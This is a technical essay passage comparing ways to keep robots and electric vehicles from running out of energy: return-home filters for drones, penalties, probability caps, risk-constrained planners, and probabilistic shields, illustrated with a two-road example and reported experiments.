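Flying robots move continuously and must decide within about a second, so it is hard to compute a threshold for every situation in advance. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler filter called eware, which checks one way home at a time.

A planner proposes the next stretch of the mission. The robot adds a route from the end of that stretch to the charger and simulates the combined plan. If the simulated battery lasts until the robot reaches the charger, the robot commits to the new plan. Otherwise, it keeps following the last plan it committed to. The robot is safe by induction. If its first plan gets it to the charger, so does every later plan, because the robot only switches to plans that pass this check.

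Unlike an exact shield, eware may turn a robot back unnecessarily, because it tests only the return route that the robot generated. Another route might have used less energy, leaving enough to carry on. In exchange, the calculation is fast enough to run during flight. Naveed, Dang and colleagues (2024) report in *meSch* that it took an average of about 150 milliseconds to find the route and 30 to simulate the plan.

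The meSch system extends the filter to a team of robots that share one charger, which may be on a moving rover. In tests, each plan consisted of 2 seconds of the mission followed by a return to the charger, with 18 seconds allowed in total. A separate check kept returns at least 15 seconds apart. If two robots were likely to need the charger too close together in time, the one with less flight time left returned early.

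Naveed and colleagues simulated four quadrotors. With the full system, the robots made eight charging visits and none fell below its minimum energy. With the energy check switched off and only the spacing rule in place, they made four visits and broke the energy limit four times. The energy check clearly prevented violations in this simulation, but a single small scenario is weak evidence of how often the full system might fail.

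A strict rule need not waste much energy. In a simulation of 40 quadrotors with a fixed charger, the filter let the robots use all but about 3% of their charge before returning. But the simulated batteries drained at known rates, so the worst case was the same as the usual case. If consumption varied as it does in Manhattan traffic, a robot that reserved enough charge for the worst case would usually return with much more left.

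*Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a later version on real quadrotors in an indoor arena. The robots stayed above their energy limit, and the filter kept working when the team replaced the exploration planner with one that followed fixed curves. This supports the claim that safety need not depend on the choice of planner, though the indoor tests did not expose the battery model to gusts of wind.

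The later version also covers a failure of the team's central coordinating computer. If a robot receives nothing by a deadline, it goes home on its last committed plan, and robots with more flight time left hover until it is their turn. The guarantee limits team size because every robot must be able to wait. If the robot with the least energy can fly for 150 seconds, and the system checks plans every second with the timings above, the limit is nine robots.

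The same method can protect other resources that run down and can be renewed. For example, a robot that navigates by camera gradually loses track of its position and can correct the error near a visual landmark. The filter can treat the accumulated error like a draining battery and keep a landmark within reach at all times.

The moving charger is harder to fit into the strict approach. The robots must estimate where the rover will be, and their errors are modeled with a normal distribution, so the errors have no upper limit. A reserve large enough for every possible error would be infinite, and no robot could leave the charger. Naveed and colleagues instead reserve enough energy to reach the farthest point of a region that contains the rover with 95% probability. With this reserve, the simulated robots returned with about 8% of their charge instead of 3%. The reserve limits the probability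 of failure from errors in the rover's estimated position but doesn't eliminate it, although the rest of the plan follows the strict rule.

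## The case for pricing exhaustion instead of forbidding it

A driver who is late can reasonably take the fast road despite a 1% chance of a flat battery. A breakdown means hours of delay and perhaps a towing fee, but people weigh losses like these against time and money every day. On the expected-cost view, an agent should treat exhaustion the same way, as one loss to weigh against others.

### The break-even rule

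Let L be the loss from exhaustion in minutes, meaning how much worse it is to be stranded on the fast road than to arrive by it. The fast road then costs 10 + 0.01 × L minutes on average, and the slow road costs 16. The slow road is better when 0.01 × L is more than 6, so when L is more than 600 minutes, or ten hours. The general rule is:

the slower policy is better when L > time saved by the faster policy / its probability of exhaustion

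If the slower policy carries some risk too, the divisor is the difference between the two probabilities.

An owner who would lose four hours to a breakdown, counting the towing fee as time, should take the fast road to save six minutes. A rover that would lose a year of work, or 525,600 minutes, should take the slower road, because saving six minutes justifies the risk only if the chance of exhaustion is below about one in 88,000.

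By this rule, a driver who takes the slow road when the risk of a breakdown is 0.01 is treating a breakdown as at least as bad as losing 600 minutes. If the driver still takes it when the risk is one in a million, that figure rises to 6 million minutes. A shield blocks the fast road at every breakdown probability above zero, so no finite loss can justify all of its choices.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs*, take the opposite view. They call expected cost a "soft" constraint because it guarantees nothing about any single run, whereas a robot needs energy in every run. On the fast road, for example, the car uses 8.03 units on average, well below its capacity of 10, and still runs out once in a hundred trips. But a designer can penalize running out instead of energy use. Brázdil and colleagues also point out that a robot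 with an empty battery has no actions left, which is a good reason for a high penalty but doesn't show that it should be infinite.

### Applying the rule to Manhattan

In the Manhattan test by Ajdarów and colleagues, the unshielded car reached its goal six more times in 100 runs than the shielded car, but it ran out of energy once. Let H be the value of reaching the goal, with a miss worth zero, and let E be how much worse exhaustion is than a miss. Going without the shield then gains 0.06 × H and loses 0.01 × E per run on average. The shield is worth using if E is more than six times H, meaning the owner would give up more than six successful trips to avoid one breakdown.

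This calculation ignores the cars' energy use. The planner's cost measure includes it, and on that measure the shielded car did worse by about 392 units per run. The break-even loss is then about 39,000 units, or 39 times the 1,000 units that an arrival is worth. Most of the difference from the first figure comes from the shielded car's extra energy use. The owner therefore has to decide which costs to count before the rule is useful.

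Both figures are as uncertain as the results behind them. Even if the six-point gap in arrivals were exact, the confidence interval for the risk of exhaustion would put the first break-even figure anywhere from about 1 to 200 times the value of a hit. If the gap is due to chance, and the shield neither reduces arrivals nor wastes energy, it is worth using at any penalty for exhaustion.

### When a finite penalty makes the best policy safe

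Penalizing exhaustion sometimes leads to the same policy as forbidding it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, every penalty above some finite threshold makes the best safe policy the best policy overall. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because an agent that never fails never incurs it.

The theorem makes four main assumptions:

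- Rewards are bounded.
- The agent discounts the future, so a reward or penalty counts for less the later it comes. Each step of delay multiplies it by a factor γ, which is less than 1.
- Once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within a fixed number of steps, T.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

The discounting matters for vehicles because a car can pass its last reachable charger long before its battery is empty. If the car has 50 steps of charge left at that point and γ is 0.9, discounting shrinks the penalty to about 1/194 of its size by the time the battery runs out. The threshold in the theorem therefore contains the factor 1/γ^T, which is about 194 here but would be only about 1.7 if γ were 0.99.

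The threshold also depends on how the task is rewarded. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they gave it a reward of 1 for being near the right height, whatever its speed, it needed a penalty of 111 to be safe everywhere. The satellite could earn that reward even when moving too fast to avoid failure. When they rewarded it only for settling at the target, any penalty above zero was enough.

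The result's main limitation is that it assumes deterministic dynamics. Without randomness, a policy either certainly fails from a given starting point or never does. If the driver knew that the fast road was congested, exhaustion there would be certain, and any penalty above 6 minutes would keep the car off it. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random dynamics where the agent can avoid failure regardless of the noise, but they don't prove it.

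### Why rarer failures need larger penalties

In the two-road example, a large enough penalty still makes the car take the slow road, but the penalty needed depends on the probability of bad traffic. It must exceed 600 minutes at a probability of 0.01 and 60,000 minutes at 0.0001, so no single penalty works for every probability above zero.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty with the same property for random environments. They multiply the range of possible rewards per step by D and divide by C. D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish the task or fail. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of failure, based on the two policies that are hardest to tell apart. With any penalty above the result, the best policy minimizes the probability of failure.

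If each minute on the road scores −1 and arrival scores 0, the range is 1, D is 16 and C is the probability of bad traffic. The formula then gives a penalty that is large enough, though a smaller one would also work.

| Probability of exhaustion on the fast road | Break-even penalty | Penalty from the formula of Nangue Tasse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 minutes (10 hours) | 1,600 minutes |
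| 0.0001 | 60,000 minutes (about 42 days) | 160,000 minutes |
| 0.000001 | 6 million minutes (over 11 years) | 16 million minutes |

To make a penalty act like a ban, a designer must therefore know roughly how rare the failure is, which a shield doesn't require. But on the expected-cost view, there is no reason to raise the penalty high enough to stop the agent from taking risks. If a breakdown really is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, the car should take the slow road when the risk is 0.01 and the fast road when it is 0.0001.

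### Experiments with penalties and constraints

Most experiments on this question come from reinforcement learning. They usually compare a fixed penalty with a Lagrangian method, in which the designer sets a limit on failures and the algorithm raises the penalty while the agent exceeds that limit and lowers it otherwise. The experiments below involve collisions, forbidden areas and unstable machines. For energy, Ajdarów and colleagues promised a comparison with a heavy penalty, but it is still missing.

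Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, trained agents to cross a simulated city. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and hitting a pedestrian or entering a military zone ended the attempt. On the larger map, the safe route was a long detour. The team tried six fixed penalties from 0.1 to 1.0, and no agent learned to reach the goal. The Lagrangian setting they selected solved the task, with an average return of 0.60, but it committed about 773 violations during training, compared with about 140 to 147 for the fixed penalties.

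On that map, the detour was safe and led to the goal, so the best policy under any of the six penalties would have taken it. But the agents probably learned to avoid danger before they had ever found the goal. Most settings in which Lagrangian agents raised the penalty fastest also ended with a return of zero.

The best fixed penalty and the selected Lagrangian setting performed similarly on a smaller map, where the agent sometimes had to repeat its last move. The fixed penalty gave a return of 0.70 with 94 violations, and the Lagrangian setting gave 0.72 with 77. A probabilistic shield, which makes dangerous choices less likely, had about 80% fewer violations than either, even when it learned the risks during training.

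The shield, which is the team's own method, had the advantage of starting with correct safety rules and noise-free sensor readings, while the other agents had to learn from their violations. The team also tested no penalty larger than the reward for reaching the goal, and counted violations during training, not those of the finished policy.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a Lagrangian penalty with a hard override, which replaces unsafe actions much as a shield does. The agent decides how long a controller can wait before its next update, and longer waits save communication. On a simulated quadrotor, the best version of the penalized agent had a violation rate of 35.4%, and the final version had a rate of 59.4%. The override allowed no violations by construction. It also saved more communication, because the agent didn't have to hedge against the penalty and could wait longer between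 updates.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues found the opposite ranking of penalties and constraints. Their agent estimates its own penalty as it learns. They tested it on a robot that must reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ends the attempt, and compared it with two constrained methods whose failure limit was set to zero. Over 10 training runs, the constrained methods learned short, risky routes and kept colliding. The agent with the learned penalty failed much less often but earned less reward.

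Their practical algorithm may work less well for rare failures, because it doesn't divide by C. In the two-road example, its penalty would start at about 16 minutes instead of 1,600 and grow only as the car ran out of energy.

### Setting the penalty and learning from it

The usual complaint about penalties is that nobody knows how large to make them. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists this as a drawback, and *SafeDojo* (2026) adds that a fixed penalty sets no boundary. An agent may keep favouring a plan that breaks the safety limit if the plan earns enough reward.

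Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty automatically, but the designer must choose how fast it changes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that these methods are sensitive to this choice and often unstable. A vehicle's owner can set the penalty more directly by estimating the loss from towing fees, repairs and missed work. The estimate can be rough, since in the two-road example the owner only needs to know whether a breakdown is worse than losing ten hours.

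Another objection is that a penalty can make learning harder. According to *FAITH* (2026), safety and performance compete within a single objective, so an update that improves one can undo progress on the other. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties make the learning signal noisier and can leave the agent too cautious.

Rarer failures make the noise worse, as the two-road example shows. With a penalty of 600 minutes and a risk of 0.01, the penalty on a single trip has a standard deviation of about 60 minutes, ten times the 6-minute difference between the roads. With a penalty of 60,000 minutes and a risk of 0.0001, the expected penalty is still 6 minutes, but the standard deviation is about 600 minutes. This is a problem for planners that estimate the expectation from simulations, which may never sample the failure, but not for planners that calculate it exactly.

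Some learning methods also reward the agent for varying its choices, which helps it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this reward, and again with deterministic dynamics, no finite penalty reproduces a ban exactly, because the agent always keeps some chance of taking an unsafe action. A larger penalty can make that chance as small as the designer likes. Above a finite threshold, the agent's most likely action in each state is also the one it would favour under the ban, so a designer can make the trained agent always take that action.

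*Safe Value Functions* also shows that penalties are a poor tool for a designer who wants to allow a fixed amount of risk. Suppose the owner accepts a 0.005 chance of exhaustion per trip. The fastest policy within that limit takes the fast road on a random half of trips. With a penalty below 600 minutes, the car always takes the fast road, and with one above 600, it never does. At exactly 600, every mixture of the two roads has the same expected cost, including always taking the fast one. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about expected cost, since they have no separate reason to keep the risk within 0.005.

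### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory gives a more general argument against an absolute ban. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey a few axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that there be some nonzero chance of C small enough that the agent would prefer a gamble between A and C to getting B for certain.

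Let A be arriving in 10 minutes, B arriving in 16 and C being stranded. The axiom says that some risk of being stranded is small enough to accept in order to save six minutes. A ban rejects every such risk, so it violates the axiom, and no utility function with finite values can reproduce the ban. Setting the utility of being stranded to minus infinity doesn't help, because a 1% risk and a 99% risk would then both have that expected utility, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the smaller one.

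A defender of the ban can reject the axiom and, for example, rank policies by their probability of exhaustion, using expected time only to break ties. This ranking obeys the other standard axioms and handles emergencies better than a strict shield does. Under it, a drone with no safe way home would head for the landing site it is most likely to reach.

Under this alternative, time hardly ever affects which route the agent chooses. Two real routes almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the agent would accept a day's delay to reduce the chance of exhaustion by one in a billion. A shield avoids this problem only because its model treats many small risks as zero.

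Other defenders say that no amount of saved time can make up for some losses. They accept that a car's owner may weigh a towing fee against time, but deny that any number of shorter trips for other people could make up for a breakdown that could kill a passenger. This is more persuasive than the same claim about a flat battery in a city street. But driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a ban on every such risk would also forbid the slow road.

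A designer can accept the axiom and still defend the ban as a working rule. If the delay is short and the possible loss is large but hard to estimate, forbidding the risk without doing the calculation may be a good way to minimize expected cost. The ban is then no longer absolute, because the designer should lift it when the delay becomes long enough or the risk is reliably known to be tiny.

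## The case for capping the probability of exhaustion

A designer may accept some risk of running out of energy but be unable to say how much speed is worth giving up to reduce it. The designer can then set a maximum acceptable probability of exhaustion and look for the fastest policy that stays within it. Planning researchers call this kind of requirement a chance constraint.

In the two-road example, a car can meet a cap of 0.5% by taking the fast road on a random half of its trips, which gives an average time of 13 minutes. For any cap Δ up to 0.01, the shortest average time is 16 − 600 × Δ minutes, so each extra 0.1 percentage points of risk saves 36 seconds. The 600 is the break-even penalty in minutes. A designer who stops at 0.5% is turning down further savings of 600 minutes per additional breakdown, even if they have never considered what penalty a breakdown should carry.

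### Arguments for and against a cap

An owner who can't say how many minutes a breakdown is worth may still be able to say that one breakdown in 200 trips is tolerable. The owner can also count breakdowns later to check roughly whether the rate stayed within the cap.

A cap also works where every plan carries some risk. Carpin (2024), in *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describes a robot that collects soil moisture samples of varying value in a vineyard with more than 55,000 vines. The robot must reach its end point, where it can recharge or swap batteries, before its travel budget runs out. Each leg uses a random amount of that budget. Carpin's tests draw these amounts from exponential distributions, which have no upper limit, so a cap of zero would rule out every route. If a trip's energy use is exponentially distributed with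 a mean of 1 unit, a battery of 5.3 units keeps the risk of exhaustion at 0.5%, and one of 13.8 units lowers it to one in a million.

Sometimes no policy keeps the risk within the cap. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) includes this case in its problem definition. The planner should then look for the highest-payoff policy among those with the lowest possible risk.

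The main objection is that a cap doesn't account for the benefit of taking the risk. Suppose the fast road saved only one second. With a cap of 1%, the car would still take it on every trip, because it gains nothing by staying below the cap. If the fast road saved a whole day instead, a car with a cap of 0.5% would still take the slow road half the time. Most owners would want the car to treat these cases differently. A designer can prevent the first result by penalizing exhaustion as well as capping its probability, but must then decide how large the penalty should be, which a cap alone doesn't require.

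The coin toss is also awkward to defend. The risk is 0.5% before the toss, but if the toss selects the fast road, the passenger then faces a risk of 1%, twice the cap. This makes no difference to a fleet owner who cares only about the total number of breakdowns. A designer who wants the cap to hold after the toss as well must rule out random choice, and the car then always takes the slow road.

### Planners that keep to a cap

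Brázdil and colleagues' planner, RAlph, searches a tree of possible futures much as POMCP does. At the ends of the branches, it looks up estimates of future payoff and risk in a table learned from earlier runs. It then solves a linear program to find how often to take each action at each point in the tree, maximizing expected payoff while keeping the estimated probability of failure within the cap. RAlph draws its next action at random with these frequencies, observes the result and plans again.

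The cap has to change after each action, because a gamble uses up some of the allowed risk even when it turns out well. In an example from Brázdil and colleagues, the cap is 0.6 and the agent takes an action that fails half the time. If the agent survives and then has probability r of failing later, the total risk from the start is 0.5 + 0.5 × r, which is within 0.6 only if r is at most 0.2. The cap must therefore drop to 0.2. If it stayed at 0.6, the total risk could reach 0.8.

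To calculate the new cap, RAlph estimates the risk it would have taken in the outcomes that did not occur as the smallest risk achievable there. This leaves more of the cap for the outcome that did occur than a cautious estimate would. The learned estimates may also be wrong, and Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge that relying on them gives up a formal guarantee.

They tested RAlph on mazes in which a robot collects gold, receives a small penalty for each step and may be destroyed if it enters a trap. The table gives the average payoff over up to 1,000 runs and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the robot was destroyed.

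| Maze | Cap of 0 | Cap of 0.1 | Loosest cap tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 (0) | 46.8 (0.094) | 52.4 (0.196), cap of 0.25 |
| 2 | 61.0 (0) | 65.8 (0.075) | 70.1 (0.136), no cap |
| 3 | 281.2 (0) | 281.7 (0.001) | 280.0 (0.005), no cap |
| 4 | 1,270.0 (0) | 1,311.1 (0.062) | 1,276.5 (0.110), no cap |

The robot stayed within the cap in every case, but its gain from taking risks varied widely. A cap of 0.1 raised the payoff by 17% in the first maze and by 3% in the fourth, but had no clear effect in the third. In the fourth maze, the robot also did better with a cap of 0.1 than with no cap, although it could have followed the same policy without one. The cap probably made the search easier. Brázdil and colleagues observed that RAlph explores a much smaller part of the model when the cap is small or zero.

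An earlier planner, RAMCP, uses a similar linear program but doesn't learn from previous runs. In the third maze, with a cap of 10%, it lost the robot in 65% of runs. Giving it five times as many simulations per decision reduced this to 41%, still far above the cap.

One small maze shows how slow a zero cap can make an agent. The robot can't move directly towards the gold without risking a slip into a trap. With some tuning, RAlph found the only risk-free policy, which is to circle through four safe cells until a random slip puts the robot in the cell next to the gold.

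Threshold UCT, the planner of Kurečka and colleagues, caps an expected total cost. This is the same as capping the probability of failure if a failure costs 1 and ends the run, since it can then happen only once. The planner estimates the best payoff available at each level of expected cost. If the cap falls between the costs of two actions, it chooses between them at random so that the expected cost equals the cap. The probability of taking the riskier action is:

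(cap − lower cost) / (higher cost − lower cost)

The probability of exhaustion is 0 on the slow road and 0.01 on the fast road, so with a cap of 0.005 the planner tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If the fast road is chosen, the planner raises the remaining cap to 0.01. Otherwise, the planner lowers it to 0.

Kurečka and colleagues prove that, with enough simulations per decision, the expected cost will not exceed the cap by more than a small margin, which the designer can choose. On their larger test problems with caps above zero, Threshold UCT kept to the cap in 80% to 100% of cases, and RAMCP did so in at most half. When the cap was zero, the planners did about equally well. RAMCP could detect whether a cost was possible but couldn't estimate its size accurately, and a planner needs that estimate only when the cap allows some risk.

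These success rates are weak evidence about caps as small as 0.5%. Kurečka and colleagues' statistical test allows a margin of 0.05 above the cap, so a planner with a cap of 0.005 could pass it while failing in 2% of runs. In Manhattan, Threshold UCT passed this test on every variant of the maintenance task, but its average measured cost was at or below the cap on only about 74% of them.

ConstrainedZero, a learning planner that Moss and colleagues published in 2024, caps the probability of failure but computes only policies that make no random choices. In the example of the two roads, with a cap of 0.5%, such a planner could never take the fast road. Kurečka and colleagues add that ConstrainedZero does not track the risk that builds up through chance outcomes, whereas RAlph and Threshold UCT do so when they update the cap.

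Carpin caps the probability of exhausting the travel budget. Some earlier methods planned with average energy use, so their robots could run out of energy and need to be recovered. Others capped this probability but fixed the whole route in advance, which can waste part of the budget when the first legs use less than expected. Carpin's planner chooses one leg at a time, checks how much of the budget that leg used, and plans again.

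For each possible next stop, the planner estimates the reward and the probability of eventually exceeding the budget. To estimate this probability, it draws random travel costs many times and counts how often the total goes over budget. It discards routes whose estimated probability is above the cap. Carpin reports that in simulation the results were competitive with those of an optimal method that takes much longer to compute.

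### Shields with a risk allowance

These planners all build the cap into their search, so a designer who changes the planner has to check again that it keeps to the cap. A probabilistic shield would avoid this by enforcing the cap separately from the planner, just as an exact shield enforces a ban.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced a simple rule for this purpose. The risk of an action is the probability of failure if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if:

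δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk among the available actions

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, at 0 it allows every action, and at 0.1 it allows any action whose risk is at most ten times the lowest.

Jansen and colleagues made the rule relative because in some states every action may be dangerous, and a fixed limit would block them all. Their rule always allows at least the safest action. The drone caught in a headwind has a 1% risk of missing one landing site and a 50% risk of missing the other, so any δ above 0.02 blocks the more dangerous site. In tests on the game Pac-Man and on simulated warehouse robots, shielded agents broke the safety rules less often than unshielded ones and learned in far fewer attempts.

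The rule fails when one of the actions has no risk. The right-hand side is then 0, so every action with any risk breaks the inequality, whatever positive δ the designer chooses. On the two roads, the shield blocks the fast road even if δ is one in a million. If the slow road instead carried a risk of 0.01%, a shield with δ = 0.01 would allow the fast road, which is 100 times as risky. If someone then made the slow road perfectly safe, the same shield would block the fast road, although the fast road had not changed.

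A designer can instead permit any action whose risk exceeds the lowest available by at most a fixed allowance, say 0.1 percentage points. This avoids the problem with zero, but the allowances add up. An agent that uses the full 0.1% at each of 50 steps fails with probability 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. An allowance of 0.01% would keep the total within 0.5%, but it would also block a single action with a risk of 0.4%, even if the agent took no other risk on the whole trip.

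Neither rule accounts for the risks the agent has already taken. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, illustrate the problem with a three-step example. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk of failure, and at each of the first two, the agent can take or avoid another 10% risk. Under a 20% cap, the agent may take one optional risk, for a total of 19%, but not both, which would bring the total to 27.1%. The second risk is therefore acceptable only if the agent avoided the first, but the relative rule with δ = 0.5 allows both.

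### The impossibility result

A shield that remembers earlier choices can handle this chain, but memory doesn't solve the problem in general. Ideally, a shield would keep every agent within the cap and never interfere with a policy already within it. An exact shield does both for a cap of zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every cap strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield can do both.

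The model has five states. From the start, the agent moves left or right with equal probability. On each side, it can choose an action that is certain to succeed or one that is certain to fail. The cap on the probability of failure is 0.5. A policy that fails on only one side is within the cap, but a policy that fails on both sides has a failure probability of 1.

Suppose chance sends the agent left and it chooses to fail. If the shield blocks this choice, it interferes with the acceptable policy that fails only on the left. If the shield allows the choice, it must block failure on the right, because otherwise an agent could fail on both sides. It then interferes with the acceptable policy that fails only on the right. For other caps, Heck and colleagues add a chance event at the start that shifts the overall probability of failure, and the same argument applies.

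The same thing can happen with the two roads. Suppose a car starts half its trips at one junction and half at another, and each junction has a fast road with a 1% risk and a slow road with none. If the overall risk is capped at 0.5%, the car may always take the fast road from the first junction or always from the second, but not both. When the car tries to take the fast road at the first junction, its record so far doesn't show what it would have done at the second.

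The cap applies to everything the agent might do, but a shield can respond only to what the agent has done so far. Checking the agent's whole policy in advance would avoid this problem, but that is often impractical for an agent that keeps learning or replans at every step. The theorem doesn't imply that the conflict arises in every model. On the original two roads, for example, a shield can allow the fast road with a probability of up to one half.

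### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can do both in every model, Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices on the paths that chance did not lead it down. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it, and starts blocking choices when the total would exceed what the cap allows. Taking the fast road at either of the two junctions adds 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which is just within the cap, so the shield allows it at both and the car's overall risk is 1%. The optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it can let an agent exceed the cap.

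The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent would have taken the greatest possible risk everywhere else. At each junction, it assumes that the car would take the fast road at the other junction, which already uses up the cap, so it blocks both fast roads. This keeps every agent within the cap, but the car always spends 16 minutes on the road, as it would under a ban.

A saturated shield keeps every agent within the cap, and allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. A model usually has many saturated shields. One allows the fast road only from the first junction, and another only from the second. Others divide the risk, allowing the fast road with probability up to p at the first junction and up to 1 − p at the second. The average trip can take 13 minutes under any of them.

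One option would be better than the other if the fast road saved six minutes at the first junction and only one at the second. The cap limits the total risk, but someone still has to decide where the agent may take that risk.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. To approach one, they start with a shield that allows only the safest choices and work through a record of what the agent has tried to do. They add each choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow is still within the cap. The result depends on the order of the record, because a risky choice of little value may use up the risk the cap allows before they reach a better one.

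A designer can also build the shield while the agent is in use. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and, if there is room within the cap, allows it from the next run onwards. The delay is necessary because, in the left-or-right example, a shield that changed during a run would allow failure on whichever side came up at random, and the agent could fail every time.

### How much these shields allow

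Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks, and a device that must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. In every test, some policy had no risk of failure. They measured permissiveness as the share of an agent's choices that the shield left unchanged over 50 steps. The table gives the results for an agent that ignores safety, with a cap of 0.2. The probability of failure is in brackets, and "constructed" means a shield built from a record of a million steps.

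| Test | Failure without a shield | Zero-risk shield | Fixed allowance | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 2.0% (0) | 73.5% (0.125) | 100% (0.125) | 2.0% (0) | 96.8% (0.125) |
| Battery device | 0.479 | 77.1% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 100% (0.165) | 76.7% (0) | 90.8% (0.097) |
| Smaller drone task | 0.240 | 20.7% (0) | 100% (0.240) | 100% (0.242) | 20.7% (0) | 65.6% (0.200) |
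| Larger drone task | 0.912 | 16.0% (0) | 91.5% (0.139) | 96.7% (0.586) | 16.0% (0) | 74.3% (0.200) |

The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues gave exactly the same results as the zero-risk shield, and the pessimistic shield was no more useful. The fixed allowance and the optimistic shield blocked almost nothing on three of the four tests and exceeded the cap on two of them. For the battery device, the optimistic shield's figure of 0.165 is probably too low, because it comes from simulations that stopped after 50 steps, while most of the other figures have no time limit.

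The constructed shield stayed within the cap and was much more permissive than the zero-risk shield, but its advantage shrank as the cap tightened. With a cap of 0.05, it allowed about 26% of choices on each drone task. With a cap of 0.01, the smallest tested, it allowed 21.8% on the smaller drone task and 16.0% on the larger one, hardly different from the zero-risk shield. It allowed 79.2% for the battery device. On this evidence, a designer who accepts only a very small risk may gain little from a probabilistic shield.

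The constructed shield also interfered with agents that needed no correction. A cautious agent on the smaller drone task had a failure probability of 0.014 without any shield, well within a cap of 0.05, but the shield still blocked about 14% of its choices. When an agent chose at random on the same task, the shield allowed no more choices than a ban did. A random agent seldom repeats the same sequence of choices, so the record probably contained little that applied to a new run. With a cap of 0.2, a simpler version that considers only the agent's current state allowed 81.2% of the random agent's choices, compared with 72.2% for the constructed shield.

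These figures measure the share of an agent's choices that a shield allows, not how much the shield slows the agent. A shield that allows 90% of choices may still block the one that would have saved the most time, and one that allows only 20% may add almost no time if the allowed choices are nearly as fast as the blocked ones.

The extra computing is manageable. In most tests, the constructed shield neared its final permissiveness after about 40,000 recorded agent steps. The version that learns while running handled at least 700 choices a second.

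The shields of Heck and colleagues would be harder to use for energy. They require known probabilities and an agent that can see its state, so they don't cover the hidden traffic in the Manhattan model. They would also need the state to include the energy level, because the probability of exhaustion may differ at every level, which a single threshold can't capture. The Manhattan model would then grow to more than 22 million states, while the largest model in the tests had about 87,000.

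Other recent methods also aim to control risk over a whole run. *ProSh* (2025) includes the remaining risk budget in the agent's state, so the agent can learn when to use it. Ascari and colleagues apply their shield to "options", courses of action lasting several steps. The shield can then assess the danger a whole manoeuvre leads to, including danger that a check on the next step alone would miss.

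## Whether a small exhaustion risk can be known

A penalty and a cap both depend on the probability of exhaustion. On the fast road that probability is 0.01 by assumption, but in practice someone has to estimate it. An exact shield needs only a complete list of possible outcomes and the energy each one uses.

Suppose a designer believes the probability of bad traffic on the fast road is 0.003, when it is really 0.01. If a breakdown is counted as 1,000 minutes, the fast road appears to average 13 minutes, penalty included, but actually averages 20. The car chooses it and loses four minutes a trip compared with the slow road. If the risk of running out of energy is instead capped at 0.5%, the car takes the fast road every time and runs out at twice the permitted rate. A shield blocks the fast road at either probability.

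The shield is vulnerable to a different mistake, an incomplete list of possible drives. If the designer lists only the clear drive, which uses 8 units, the shield lets any car with at least 8 units take the fast road, and one trip in a hundred ends in a breakdown. The proof that exhaustion has probability zero still holds, but only for the designer's incorrect model.

### What the Manhattan model leaves out

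The Manhattan model's builders simplified a distribution of travel times into three consumption levels for each stretch of road. Neither their paper nor the later one by Ajdarów and colleagues explains how the builders chose the three values, though the code for the environment is public in *FiMDPEnv*.

The highest value matters most, because the shield's thresholds depend on it. If it is the average of the slowest third of drives, many drives in that third use more energy than the model allows for. If it is the worst drive on record, only a drive worse than any in the data would exceed it. Policies that are "safe" under these two models can therefore carry quite different risks in real driving.

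One unusually slow stretch is unlikely to strand a shielded car, because the shield keeps enough energy for the highest consumption assumed on every stretch before the next charger. Suppose there are 20 stretches, the highest consumption assumed for each is 10 units, and the car normally uses 6. The shield requires 200 units. If one stretch takes 30 units and the others take 6, the car uses only 144. Leaving a condition out of the assumptions is dangerous when it raises consumption on every stretch at once.

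Weather and driving style can both change how much energy a car uses. *Improving Viability of Electric Taxis by Taxi Service Strategy Optimization* (2017), which also concerns New York, counts both the energy that moves a car and the energy used by its auxiliary systems, which depends heavily on temperature. The paper also cites evidence that mild driving can use 30% to 40% less energy than aggressive driving. It multiplies normal consumption by 0.8 for a mild driver and by 1.2 for an aggressive one.

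With that multiplier, an aggressive driver needs 8.4 units for each leg of the slow road instead of 7. The shield allows the slow road when the car has at least 7 units, so a car that leaves the junction with 8 would run out on a road the model treats as risk-free. A car with a full battery of 10 would still arrive.

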